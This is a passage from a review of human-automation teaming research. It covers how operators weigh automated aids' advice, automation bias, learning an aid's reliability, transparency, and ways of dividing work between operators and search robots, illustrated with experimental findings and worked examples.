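The aid raised people's d′ by 0.54, about a third of the 1.54 gain that optimal weighting would have produced. Their results came closest to probability matching, a rule for settling disagreements that doesn't take into account how clear the picture was.

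When the partners agree, the team gives their shared answer, and when they disagree, it flips a coin and is right half the time. Its accuracy is therefore exactly midway between the partners' individual accuracies, so it can never beat its better member.

The coin-flip rule best matches what people did in a more realistic task. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), volunteers searched coloured X-ray images of luggage for a knife, with and without an aid that was again right 93% of the time. The three experiments varied when the aid gave its answer, how much people knew about the target, and how common the knives were. Performance was similar throughout, and lower than with the dots. Looking for a knife in a cluttered bag is much more like looking for a hand in rubble than sorting dots is, so this result is more worrying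 for search robots.

People seem to work better with a human partner than with an automated aid. According to *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people working with an aid that had a d′ of 3 were much less efficient than pairs of human collaborators. This may be partly because two people are often about equally good at the task, so they lose little by giving both opinions the same weight.

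### A threshold that moves too little

The leading explanation is that people move their threshold in the direction the aid suggests after each answer, but not far enough, so their thresholds for flagged and unflagged images are too close together. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) calls this strategy "sluggish".

Signal detection theory gives the right distance. Suppose targets and non-targets are equally common, misses and false alarms are equally bad, and the aid is as reliable when it flags an image as when it does not. Then the operator should move the threshold away from the halfway point by

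best shift = ln(odds that the aid is right) ÷ operator's d′

where ln is the natural logarithm and the shift is in standard deviations. For an aid that is right 93% of the time, the odds are about 13 to 1 and the logarithm is 2.59. Bartlett and McCarley's volunteers had an average d′ of about 2.17 alone, so they should have shifted by 1.19. The estimated shifts were 0.54 when the aid's answer was yes and 0.60 when it was no, about half of what they should have been.

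The cost of a half-hearted shift is easier to see in rescues and spoiled cases. These figures follow from the theory for an operator with a d′ of 2.17 and an aid that is right 93% of the time, if their errors are independent:

| Operator's shift | Aid's errors rescued | Aid's correct answers spoiled | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (aid ignored) | 86% | 14% | 86% |
| About half (0.57) | 70% | 5% | 93% |
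| Full (1.19) | 46% | 1% | 95% |

The ideal operator lets more than half of the aid's errors through. An operator who shifts half as far toward the aid's advice catches more errors but wrongly overrides four times as many correct answers. Because correct answers are 13 times as common as errors, that operator performs no better than the aid alone. An inspector who reviewed only the errors would probably still call the ideal operator over-reliant.

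The volunteers did even worse, at about 90%. One likely reason is that they varied in how far they shifted. Ignoring the aid puts a person's score seven points below the half-shift, but shifting perfectly puts it only two points above, so a mixed group scores lower than its average shift would suggest.

Bartlett and McCarley also fitted a different account almost equally well, in which each person follows the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, however clear the picture is. To fit the data, that share had to vary between people from never to always. The researchers thought it unlikely that people would have no common tendency at all, and preferred the sluggish threshold, which also appears when experimenters change how common targets are. The difference matters to a robot's designer because clearer images should help operators choose when to overrule the aid only if the threshold account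 is right. Under that account, operators mostly overrule the aid when they see strong evidence against it. If they instead defer at random, clearer images would improve only their own judgments.

The formula also predicts that people who never shift much will waste more of an aid's potential benefit as the aid becomes more reliable. For an operator with a d′ of 2.17, the best shift is only 0.19 with an aid that is right 60% of the time, but 0.80 at 85% and 1.46 at 96%. A small shift is therefore nearly right for the 60% aid but increasingly inadequate for the other two. Experimenters have tested people with aids of these three reliabilities, and the results fit the prediction. The 85% and 96% aids improved people's performance, while the 60% aid did not. Yet people came close to the best possible result with the 60% aid and fell far short of it as reliability rose.

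A harder task should have the same effect, since halving the operator's d′ doubles the best shift. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) varied both task difficulty and the aid's reliability, with 127 people. They fell short of the best strategy in every condition, and furthest short when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when they most needed to rely on the aid. They lost substantial accuracy as a result. This is a problem for a team trying to beat its robot, because the more reliable the robot is, the fewer cases the team can spoil and still beat it.

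### The 70% crossover

In an often-quoted 2007 analysis, Wickens and Dixon gathered 35 data points from 20 studies of imperfect diagnostic automation and related the aid's reliability to how much it helped. People did better with the aid than without it when its reliability was above about 0.70, and worse when it was below that. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, put the crossover at around 0.75, or a d′ of 1.35.

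The crossover is surprising, because an aid that is right 60% of the time in an even two-way choice still carries some information, and an ideal user could not do worse with it than without it. The losses must come from people who rely on the aid too much or are distracted by it. Wickens and Dixon compared them to swimmers holding on to a concrete life preserver.

The crossover at 70% reliability comes from comparing the team with the unaided human, so it doesn't show whether a team beats its robot. Below the crossover, a team can do worse than its operator alone and still beat a weak robot. In the dots task, the aid was far above the crossover and helped people, but the team still scored three points lower than the aid alone. Designers therefore can't use 70% as the reliability at which a team starts to outperform its robot.

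*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) shows both results in one experiment. Eighty students played factory inspectors who had to pass or reject products by the length of bars on a screen. Half worked with an aid that was better than they were, and half with one that was worse. The table gives d′ in each case, with the equivalent accuracy at the halfway threshold. The team figures are for students who received no feedback during the main task, and the bottom row comes from Meyer and Kuchar's formula for yes-or-no advice.

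| | Good aid | Weak aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid alone | 2.6 (90%) | 1.05 (70%) |
| People alone | 1.79 (81%) | 1.79 (81%) |
| Team | 2.0 (84%) | 1.60 (79%) |
| Best possible team | 2.93 (93%) | 1.93 (83%) |

With the good aid, the students did not do reliably better than they had alone, and they did much worse than the aid itself. With the weak aid, they did worse than they had alone but still clearly better than the aid. Wiczorek and Meyer argue that the students should have ignored the weak aid. By the formula, using it perfectly would have gained them only about two percentage points, so they would have lost little by ignoring it.

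Wiczorek and Meyer had expected people to rely on the aid when they trusted it more than themselves, and on their own judgment otherwise. The ratings gave little support to this. Students' self-confidence did not predict how much they used either aid, and they used the weak aid even though they trusted it less than themselves. They trusted the good aid about as much as themselves (3.35 against 3.48 on a five-point scale), though it performed much better than they did.

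Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that people treat the job as teamwork, in which each member should contribute something. They cite research on human advisers in which even experts took about 20% of the advice novices offered, while novices took no more than 40% of the advice available to them. A person who thinks this way will rely too much on a bad aid and too little on a good one. The idea fits the results well, but Wiczorek and Meyer came up with it after seeing them, and their experiment did not vary what the students thought their responsibilities were.

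### Accepting bad advice

Researchers describe two forms of over-reliance. Complacency means checking the automation less than it needs, so that its failures go unnoticed. Automation bias means using its output as a substitute for looking and thinking, which leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the operator does nothing because no alert came. For example, a detector misses a survivor, and the operator, who has stopped watching the raw video, misses the survivor too. In an error of commission, the operator acts on a wrong alert, for example by sending diggers to a spot where the flagged image, on a second look, shows only an empty coat.

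Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the evidence in 2010 and traced both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with watching the automation. Both experts and novices show it, and simple practice does not remove it. Training and instructions do not prevent automation bias either.

Operators are most likely to miss failures when failures are rare, and this need not be laziness. A check finds an error about one time in ten if the detector is wrong in 10% of cases, but only one time in a hundred if it is wrong in 1%, and it takes the same time and attention either way. An operator with other work to do is sensible to check less as errors become rarer, unless they have very serious consequences. But this operator is probably looking elsewhere when the rare error occurs, and has had few chances to learn what such an error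 looks like.

These lapses lower a team's accuracy only slightly, because a reliable detector makes few errors for the operator to correct. They become serious when each miss has grave consequences, as in a search for survivors.

False alarms and misses also affect an operator's attention differently. Frequent false alarms make operators slower to respond to alerts or inclined to dismiss them (the "cry-wolf" effect), whereas frequent misses make them unwilling to relax while the system is silent. Wickens and Colcombe studied this with student pilots, who had to keep a cursor inside a target, much as they would hold a course, while watching a display of nearby aircraft for possible collisions. In one experiment the alert produced equal numbers of misses and false alarms, and in another it produced four false alarms for every miss. Pilots complied less with the second alert, but they kept the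 cursor on target better and judged conflicts more accurately. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that misses did more harm and that some extra false alarms were justified. This supports using a lax detector threshold despite the cry-wolf effect, at least at that ratio. The same may not be true in the much more extreme case of a search where nearly every flag is false.

A complete breakdown, which leaves the operator to do the job by hand, is a bigger failure than a wrong answer. How well people perform after one is related to the degree of automation, which is higher when the system takes over more of the four stages from information acquisition to action, or does more within one of them. Across 16 experiments that compared different degrees, more automation went with better performance while it worked, with an average rank correlation of +0.51 (on a scale from −1 to +1). In the nine experiments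 that also tested people after a complete breakdown, more automation went with worse performance after it, with an average correlation of −0.34. This pattern is usually called the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall further.

The pattern looked stronger in six experiments where the automation ranged from analysing information to choosing an action. The correlations were +0.68 during normal work and −0.90 after a breakdown, which agrees with the advice to automate decisions less fully than information. But only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 rests on little evidence. The correlations also come from rankings based on statistical significance, so they don't show how large the losses were.

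These losses reduce what the operator can save when the robot has broken down and the whole mission depends on the operator. The team still does no worse than its robot would alone, because a broken-down robot achieves nothing by itself.

Jamieson and Skraaning, who doubt the four-stage model, also dispute the trade-off. They did not find it among professional operators in realistic simulations of nuclear plant control. Their objection has some merit, since 15 of the 18 experiments in the pooled data used novices, mostly students. Professional operators have procedures and long experience of their plant, which might protect them when the automation fails. But researchers can seldom recruit many professionals for realistic simulator studies, so these studies could miss a moderate effect, and the three pooled experiments with experts did not differ noticeably from the rest. The trade-off is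 well supported for people new to a task, but it is still unclear whether it holds for an experienced robot crew.

### Learning how reliable an aid is

Laboratory volunteers are often told how reliable an aid is, but operators in the field have to learn this from experience, and the reliability may change when the light fades or dust rises. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, analysed three experiments in which 240 students classified ships with an automated adviser. After each ship, they saw whether the adviser had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right about the next one. In most conditions, the adviser's reliability changed without warning; in one, it alternated between 95% and 55% every 40 ships.

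The estimates moved towards the true reliability but lagged behind it and never quite reached it. The adviser's latest answer also had a large effect, much larger than a single case deserves. Strickland and colleagues compared several models of how people might learn, and the most successful overall builds on a simple rule:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (latest result − old estimate)

The latest result is 1 if the adviser was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α sets the speed of learning. In the winning model, a person keeps two such estimates, one updated slowly and one updated quickly. The person reports the slow estimate unless the two differ too much, and then switches to the fast one.

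In the condition that began at 95%, typical fitted values were 0.03 for the slow α, 0.35 for the fast α, and 0.30 for the gap that triggers the switch. If both estimates stand at 90% and the adviser makes one mistake, the slow estimate falls to 87% and the fast one to 59%. The gap is just under 0.30, so the person still reports 87%. A second consecutive mistake lowers the slow estimate to 85% and the fast one to 38%, so the person reports 38%. An adviser that is right 90% of the time will sometimes make two consecutive mistakes by chance, and an operator who reacts like this will start to overrule good advice.

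The slow estimate has the opposite weakness. With an α of 0.03, it takes about 23 cases to move halfway to a new level of reliability. If a detector becomes less reliable when a robot enters a smoky room, but its errors are scattered rather than consecutive, the operator may keep accepting its output for much of the search. So the same way of learning can cause both over-reliance and under-reliance.

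People varied a great deal. One model clearly fitted better than the others for 83% of them, and between 7% and 47% of these people showed no learning, depending on the condition. Strickland and colleagues modelled only people's beliefs about the adviser, which don't always determine whether they follow it. The students also found out the right answer every time. An operator searching a collapsed building seldom finds out what was in an image that everyone passed over, so operators probably learn more slowly there.

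### Feedback and explanations

Telling people how they are doing can reduce under-reliance. In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, half of the students saw after each decision whether they had been right. With the good aid, their d′ was 2.48, against 2.0 for students without this feedback. A d′ of 2.48 is equivalent to 89% correct, almost as good as the aid's 90%. With the weak aid, feedback changed nothing. Feedback does not always work with a good aid either. Bartlett and McCarley's volunteers also saw the result of every decision and still did worse than their aid. In a real search, somebody would also have to know the right answers in time to pass them on.

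Designers have put more hope in transparency, which means showing operators how the automation reached its advice or how certain that advice is. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, with 193 people who chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicle, and hazards such as thunderstorms could change all three. A program recommended one of the two vehicles. It was right in 65% of missions for some participants and 90% for others. Its errors came from leaving out a hazard or miscalculating its effect. All participants saw the program's final scores for the vehicles, and half also saw which hazards it had counted and how much it had added or subtracted for each.

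The fuller display helped people accept good advice. Gegoff and colleagues counted a success when the program recommended the right vehicle and the participant both chose it and correctly judged whether the program's information was accurate. The success rate rose from 88% to 94%. People also reached correct decisions faster, in 13.5 seconds on average instead of 18, and reported a slightly lower workload. With the basic display, people made poorer use of correct recommendations when they came from the less reliable program, but the fuller display removed that difference.

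The fuller display did not help participants reject bad advice from the 90% program. When that program recommended the wrong vehicle, they chose the right one 65% of the time with the fuller display and 67% with the basic one. With the 65% program and the fuller display, they did so 76% of the time. An omitted hazard left a visible gap on the screen that could have revealed the mistake, but participants using the 90% program apparently did not look closely because they had come to expect good advice. Nobody tracked their eyes, so they may instead have looked and not understood.

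Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested two kinds of transparency in a simulated ship-steering task, in which an aid recommended turning left or right to avoid another ship. In an earlier study, people had often refused correct advice to turn left, because the rules of the sea favour passing behind the other ship, which here meant turning right. For the first experiment, with 72 students, Pharmer and colleagues made the aid take this rule into account and explained to participants that it did.

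Participants now followed correct advice to turn left 61% of the time, compared with 48% in the earlier study. They also followed wrong advice less often, 68% of the time instead of 85%. However, the aid's calculations had changed along with the instructions, and the two studies had different participants, so the explanation may not account for all of the improvement.

Participants also did worse than the aid would have done alone. The aid was right about 28 of the 32 turns, so always following it would have been right 87.5% of the time. Participants followed its advice on 72% of the turns where it was right and 68% of those where it was wrong, so they could barely tell good advice from bad. By the aid's own scoring, they chose the better direction at most about 67% of the time.

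The second experiment, with 56 students, tested whether displaying the aid's confidence helps. This time the aid was correct on 24 of the 32 turns, and half of the participants saw its confidence as a percentage beside each recommendation. They followed the advice 75.3% of the time, compared with 72.2% for the other participants, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They followed wrong advice 60.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the others, again with no reliable difference. Both groups passed the other ship at similar distances.

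This is weaker evidence against confidence displays than it appears, because the displayed figures were poor guides. On the easiest turns, the aid was never wrong but displayed a confidence of only 75% to 80%. On the hardest, it was wrong 41% of the time but still displayed 65% to 69%. Participants who trusted these numbers would have had little reason to treat easy and hard turns differently. They already made some distinction without help, following the advice in 81% of easy cases and 64% of hard ones. The scoring is also questionable. When the aid's advice was scored as wrong, people who rejected it passed about 21 pixels from the other ship, compared with 57 for those who followed it, so following the advice was often safer.

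Transparency has had better results in other experiments. Pharmer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which it brought a large average gain in accuracy and a moderate one in speed. But a team that performs better with an explanation than without one can still perform worse than its robot alone.

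## Ways of dividing the work between operator and robot

In most of the experiments so far, the automation gave advice on every case and a person then decided every case. That arrangement lets the person spoil any correct answer the automation produces. Designers can divide the work in other ways, and four are common:

| Division | In the collapsed building | Effect on rescues and spoiled cases |
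|---|---|---|
| By subtask | The detector searches the images and the operator confirms or cancels what it finds | The operator has more time for the detector's errors |
| By case | The robot decides clear images itself and refers doubtful ones to the operator | The operator never touches most of the images the robot gets right, so cannot spoil them |
| By stage | The robot gathers and analyses information and the operator decides what to do | The operator sees the evidence needed to catch an error |
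| By authority | A rule settles who wins when operator and robot disagree | The rule determines which errors get through |

Real systems usually combine several of these.

### By subtask

Farm robots were an early test of this division, because leaves hide fruit and the detectors of the time missed many targets and raised many false alarms. Bechar, Edan and Meyer (2006), in *Optimal collaboration in human-robot target recognition systems*, compared four levels of collaboration:

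1. Manual: the operator finds and marks every target without help.
2. Robot recommends: the software proposes targets. The operator confirms the right ones, ignores the wrong ones and marks any that the software missed.
3. Operator supervises: the software's marks stand unless the operator cancels them. The operator cancels false alarms and marks missed targets.
4. Fully autonomous: the software marks the targets alone.

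To choose between the levels, they developed an objective function, a formula that puts a single value on the whole system's performance. Bechar, Meyer and Edan set it out in full in 2009. In simplified form,

value = *G* × hits − *M* × misses − *F* × false alarms − *T* × time − *C* × actions

*G* is the gain from each hit, *M* and *F* are the penalties for each miss and false alarm, *T* is the cost of each second, and *C* is the cost of each action the robot takes on a marked object, such as reaching for a melon. The full version can also reward the system for correctly passing over an object. The hits and errors at each level depend on both partners' sensitivity and thresholds.

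Detector A from the earlier example finds 70 of 100 targets on its own and raises 10 false alarms. An operator with a d′ of 2 who looks at all 200 images and makes ideal use of the detector's marks would find about 89 targets, with about 10 false alarms. In theory, the result is the same whether the robot recommends or the operator supervises, but supervising takes less effort. A supervising operator cancels about 7 marks and adds about 26, while an operator who has to confirm every target marks about 99 objects.

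Supervision therefore takes less effort when most of the software's marks are right, but confirming marks takes less effort when targets are rare. In the earlier search with 10 survivors in 1,000 images, 99 of Detector A's 106 marks are false alarms, so it is quicker to confirm the 7 correct marks than to cancel the rest. If the operator runs out of time under supervision, the unchecked images keep the robot's answers, but if marks count only once someone confirms them, every correct mark the operator doesn't reach becomes a spoiled case.

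Full autonomy is best when the operator's time is worth more than the corrections the operator would make. If looking at an image takes two seconds, the operator in this example spends 400 seconds to gain about 19 targets, or about 21 seconds per target. A rescue service would gladly spend that time, but a melon grower might not. Manual work is best when the detector is so poor that reading its marks takes more time than they save.

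Oren, Bechar and Edan later analysed the same four levels with more attention to the operator's reaction time. People usually take longest over objects near their threshold, so the cases where human help is most useful to a detector can also take the longest to check. The best level can also change during a job as targets become more or less common. In simulations based on human results from a melon-detection experiment, switching levels automatically as conditions changed improved performance, in some cases by more than 90%.

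Experiments with farm images support collaboration, though they report different measures. *Human-Machine Collaboration for Melons Detection* (2000) found that adding an operator cut detection time by 20% and the number of operations by 40%. Bechar and Edan (2003), in *Human-robot collaboration for improved target recognition of agricultural robots*, also found more detections and shorter detection times on images taken in the field. Berenstein and Edan (2017), in *Human-robot collaborative site-specific sprayer*, built a robot whose remote operator helped identify targets, and it sprayed 50% less material. The saving alone does not show that the team outperformed its robot, because a robot that missed targets would also spray less.

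### By case

A robot that decides clear cases itself needs a rule for which cases to refer to the operator. According to *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026), if all errors are equally bad and there is no need to save the operator's time, the best rule is to refer a case only if the human's answer is more likely to be right than the machine's best answer. Even an ideal model can gain from referring cases, because the human may have information the model lacks. For example, an operator might know from a neighbour which room a family slept in.

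Referral also relieves the operator of the difficult task of judging when the robot is likely to be wrong. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 2013) uses a simple probability analysis to show that considering an aid's advice without always accepting it helps only if the user can recognise when the aid, or the user, is likely to be wrong, and is otherwise counterproductive. When the robot refers its own doubtful cases, its confidence scores are used to make that judgment, so the division works only as well as those scores identify the robot's errors.

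The simple rule does not account for people getting worse as their caseload grows. Suppose a robot classifies 50 images. It gets 19 of the 20 clear ones right and 70% of the 30 doubtful ones. The operator is right 90% of the time but can check only 10 images before the deadline, and the system guesses on any referred images the operator doesn't reach.

| Images referred | Clear images right | Doubtful images right | Total |
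|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 21 | 40 (80%) |
| 10 doubtful ones | 19 | 9 from the operator, 14 from the robot | 42 (84%) |
| All 30 doubtful ones | 19 | 9 from the operator, 10 by guessing | 38 (76%) |

The operator is better than the robot on every doubtful image, yet referring all 30 to the operator makes the team less accurate than the robot alone. The operator checks 10 of them, which adds two correct answers. On the other 20, guessing corrects 3 of the robot's errors but replaces 7 of its correct answers with wrong ones. The team could avoid this loss by using the robot's answers for unchecked images, but that would not help if an overloaded operator rushed through all 30 and did them badly.

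Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, worked out the best policy for an operator whose accuracy depends on the load. For each case, the robot calculates a referral index:

referral index = expected cost if the robot decides − expected cost if the operator decides, given the load

For any fixed number of referrals, it is best to refer the cases with the highest indices. The robot adds up these indices for each permitted number of referrals and picks the number with the largest total. An extra referral brings its own benefit but lowers the index of every other referred case, because the operator has less time for each.

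Their experiment used a simulated radar screen, on which people classified moving objects as hostile or not. A missed hostile object cost 12 points and a false alarm 8. Following the supplied decision rule correctly caught 87% of hostile objects and gave false alarms on 4.6% of the others. Kaza and colleagues found that a simple model roughly matched what people did: a person needs 12 seconds per object, finishes 10 in a two-minute round, and leaves the rest to a coin flip. These figures give the following indices:

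| Robot's estimate that the object is hostile | Robot's expected cost | Index with 10 referrals | Index with 15 referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.1 |
| 40% | 4.8 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| 70% | 2.4 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| 95% | 0.4 | −1.1 | −2.6 |

A negative index means that the robot should keep the case. Objects at 40% are the most worth referring, because at that level the robot's two possible errors have the same expected loss. At 70% the robot's judgment is still quite uncertain, and referral is worthwhile with 10 objects in the round but not with 15.

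In the first part of the experiment, Kaza and colleagues measured how accuracy changed as people received 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects per round. In the second, 14 people worked with two referral policies on the same 12 batches of 30 objects. One policy always referred 7 random objects, while the other used the index and rarely referred more than 9. The index policy had lower costs, and the difference was far too large to be due to chance. In separate simulations it lowered costs by at least 15%. A version that used the index to choose a fixed number of cases did almost as well, which is useful if swings in workload tire the operator.

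However, choosing objects at random is a weak baseline, and the experiment did not compare either policy with the robot alone. The estimates of human performance may also be too favourable at high loads, because Kaza and colleagues excluded anyone who completed less than 55% of the tasks. This removed 10 of the 28 people in the first part, probably those who most needed a lighter load.

The model also assumes that the operator judges each referred case without seeing the robot's evidence. This prevents over-reliance but loses the gain from weighing two opinions together. The model also treats each round separately, which suited an experiment in which people could rest between rounds. In a long search, accuracy may also depend on how many cases the operator has already handled. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) cites a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis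 after reading 162 cases in a day, when 50 was typical. Its proposed method keeps a running count of the human's workload and models accuracy as rising with practice, then falling with fatigue. Each referral then affects accuracy on later cases as well as current ones.

With more than one operator, it also matters which operator receives each case. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) compared adaptive with random allocation of robot failures between two operators who were also solving Sudoku puzzles. Operators resolved 85% of failures within a time limit with adaptive allocation, compared with 69% with random allocation, and solved puzzles at the same rate in both conditions.

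### By stage

Crocoll and Coury's air-defence experiment is one reason to let the robot inform and the operator decide. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman tested this division further in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007). Eighteen participants matched enemy targets with friendly units that could attack them, while also doing a second task. Information automation gave the facts about the possible pairings. Decision automation recommended which pairings to choose, and the most directive of its three forms gave a single best choice. The automation was right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other.

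When the automation was right, participants decided faster than they did without it. When the 80% reliable automation was wrong, all three forms of decision automation reduced accuracy more than information automation did. When the 60% reliable automation was wrong, both kinds reduced accuracy. The advantage of information over recommendations appeared only with the more reliable automation, perhaps because people expected good advice from it, as with Gegoff and colleagues' 90% reliable program.

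Recommendations may also stop people from overruling the automation when it is right, so this does not settle which kind of automation gives the better team. If recommendations lower the share of errors that people rescue by 10 percentage points, then at 80% reliability they make up for it by lowering the share of correct outputs that people spoil by only 2.5 points. At 95% reliability, about half a point is enough. The case for leaving the decision to the operator is therefore strongest when the automation is only moderately reliable or when its uncorrected errors are especially serious.

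A related argument is that making the decision keeps the operator alert. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer located and identified a target while the pilot kept control of weapon release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under this arrangement than under full automation. They also made smaller tracking errors with either form of automation than by hand. The study measured attention and control, so it does not show that pilots would have caught a misidentified target.

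Giving the operator and the robot separate stages of the work may be better than having them share a single stage. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* separated generating options from choosing between them. When the human and the computer generated options jointly, performance was significantly worse than when either did so alone. Automating the choice improved performance only slightly, but it lowered the operator's workload and improved awareness of the situation. These benefits count against keeping all decisions with the human. An operator who doesn't have to choose may have more attention left to notice what is going on.

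### By authority

The rule for settling disagreements between operator and robot can determine whether the team outperforms the robot alone. Suppose Detector A and an operator with a d′ of 2 judge the 200 images separately, and their errors are independent. If both must agree before anyone digs, rescuers find about 59 survivors and dig in 2 wrong places. Compared with the detector alone, this rule removes 8 of 10 false alarms but loses 11 of 70 survivors, and accuracy falls from 80% to 79%. If either can order a dig, rescuers find about 95 survivors and dig in 24 wrong places, and accuracy rises to 85%. Misses are usually the worse error for a search team, so it should let the operator add digs to those the detector orders.

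A robot can also have the authority to overrule the human. In *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation* (Natarajan, Xue and colleagues, 2024), people steered a simulated robot across a frozen lake with holes and slippery patches. The person and the robot each had incomplete and partly wrong information about the ice. When the robot's software judged a move to be dangerous or wasteful, it could block the move or replace it with its own, with or without an explanation. It let the person's move go ahead if they insisted.

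In a study of 29 participants, every kind of intervention led to higher scores than leaving the person in sole control, and scores were highest when the robot replaced the person's move. Explanations made no significant difference to performance, but most participants preferred the robot that blocked a move and explained why, and liked the one that took control without explanation least. In a second study, which analyzed data from 25 people, the software estimated how willing each person was to comply and used that estimate to choose when and how to intervene. This adaptive version scored higher than the fixed rules, and 68% of participants liked it best. Neither study tested the robot navigating alone, so the results show only augmentation, meaning a gain over the unassisted human.

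People may object less when the robot's authority covers planning. Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, in *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, set up a small assembly line. A participant, a human assistant and a mobile robot had to fetch and build eight kits of Lego parts. The robot could only fetch. Its scheduling program always decided the order of the work, but the authority to assign tasks varied. All 24 participants tried each arrangement:

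| Who assigned the tasks | Time to make the schedule | Time to assemble |
|---|---|---|
| Robot assigned everything | 30 s | 520 s |
| Participant chose their own tasks, robot assigned the rest | 108 s | 564 s |
| Participant assigned everything | 315 s | 582 s |

Task assignment went better when the robot did it alone than under either arrangement that gave the participant a say. Participants gave themselves 11% to 12% more work than the program would have given them, and often had the robot fetch kits for them when the program would have sent it to help the assistant. Participants were most willing to work with the robot again when it assigned all the tasks, although Gombolay and colleagues had expected them to like partial control best. One participant who preferred to assign tasks themselves called taking the thinking away from workers "soul-sucking".

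In a second experiment, the robot was replaced as co-leader by a person who secretly used the same scheduling program. Participants who chose their own tasks now took about 11% less work than the program would have given them, so the tendency to take on too much may have come from working with a robot. Gombolay and colleagues note that it could also fade with experience.

The assembly task suited the program. It had each person's working times, which the experimenters had measured during training, and nothing unexpected happened that only a human would have noticed. The participants, however, were scheduling this work for the first time. Gombolay and colleagues cite research in which veteran operators using rules of thumb sometimes planned better than optimisation algorithms. A robot's authority over a plan should therefore depend on how much of the relevant information its program has.

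Even a robot that makes no mistakes can hinder its partner. *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012) tested this in a computer game in which a person and a software agent collected coloured blocks from nine rooms and delivered them in a set order. Neither could see the other, and each saw only the blocks in the room it was in. The agent always carried out its tasks correctly and remembered what it had seen, but it told its partner only when it had finished a task.

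Twenty-four students played at four levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, they directed each of the agent's steps, such as entering a room or picking up a block. The next level combined some of these steps into single commands. At the third, they told the agent to find or deliver a colour, and it worked out where to search. At the highest, they told it once to achieve the goal, and it decided everything else.

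As autonomy increased, students gave fewer commands and found the agent less demanding, but they also found it harder to tell what it was doing or would do next. At the highest level, the partners wasted effort holding blocks of the same colour, and the agent blocked the human's way into rooms far more often than at any other level. Five of the ten blocks lost in the experiment were lost at this level. The agent was almost never idle, yet the team gained nothing from the extra activity. Most students (63%) thought the third level had performed best, and only 17% chose the highest.

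Average completion time fell over the first three levels and rose at the fourth, as Johnson and colleagues had predicted, but the differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20). They also point out that 83% of students were not fastest at the highest level, but with four levels, 75% would be expected even if autonomy made no difference. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that coordination broke down but only weak evidence that the team became slower. Johnson and colleagues also did not time the most autonomous agent alone, though it could have finished the whole task without help.

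They attribute the breakdown to neglected interdependence. Each partner's best action depended on what the other was doing, but the design gave the partners no way to share that information. A message naming the block the agent was about to fetch might have prevented much of the duplicated work without reducing the agent's autonomy. The experiment did not test such messages.

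## Simulated missions with several robots and adaptive help

The students in Johnson and colleagues' study struggled to keep track of a single software partner. An operator in charge of several robots has more to follow, and the robots may all need help at once. Many experiments on such teams use simulated military missions, in which one person supervises a mix of air and ground vehicles. In a simulation, researchers can set the automation's reliability exactly and rerun the same mission without the operator's input to measure what the robots achieve alone.

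### How many robots one person can supervise

Neglect time is how long a robot can work usefully without the operator, and interaction time is how long the operator then has to spend on it. While one robot works alone, the operator can attend to the others, so

largest number of robots = 1 + neglect time ÷ interaction time

If each robot in the collapsed building can search by itself for 60 seconds and then needs the operator for 20, the limit is 1 + 60/20, or four robots. The operator visits each one in turn and gets back to the first just as it needs help again. With six robots, a full round takes 120 seconds and each robot spends 40 of them waiting, so six robots do no more work than four.

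Mistakes by the automation lower the limit. If each robot also stops halfway through its 60 seconds because it mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, and the operator needs another 20 seconds to deal with the stop, neglect time falls to 30 seconds and the limit to two robots. Even without these stops, switching between robots lowers the limit. If the operator needs 10 seconds to work out what a robot has been doing, each visit takes 30 seconds, and the operator can handle three robots instead of four.

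Even these figures leave the operator no time for anything else. Cummings, How and colleagues (2011), in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, cite research in which performance dropped significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. In the first example, each robot takes up a quarter of the operator's time, so the operator could handle two robots but not three without passing that level. More autonomous robots have longer neglect times, so the number of robots and their level of autonomy have to suit each other. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, say that designers need good measures to answer questions such as how many robots a team should have, how autonomous the robots should be, and when their level of autonomy should change.

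The formula describes robots that stop and wait for the operator. If they keep working without the operator, extra robots still add to the team's result, but the operator can correct a smaller share of their errors. With enough robots, the team does about as well as the robots would alone.

Extra robots may not improve performance. In *Human-Robot Interaction in the Context of Simulated Route Reconnaissance Missions*, Chen, Durlach and colleagues (2008) gave operators a drone, a ground vehicle that mostly drove itself, a ground vehicle they drove remotely, or all three. Operators with all three found no more targets than those with only the drone or only the self-driving vehicle, and they were less likely to finish in time.

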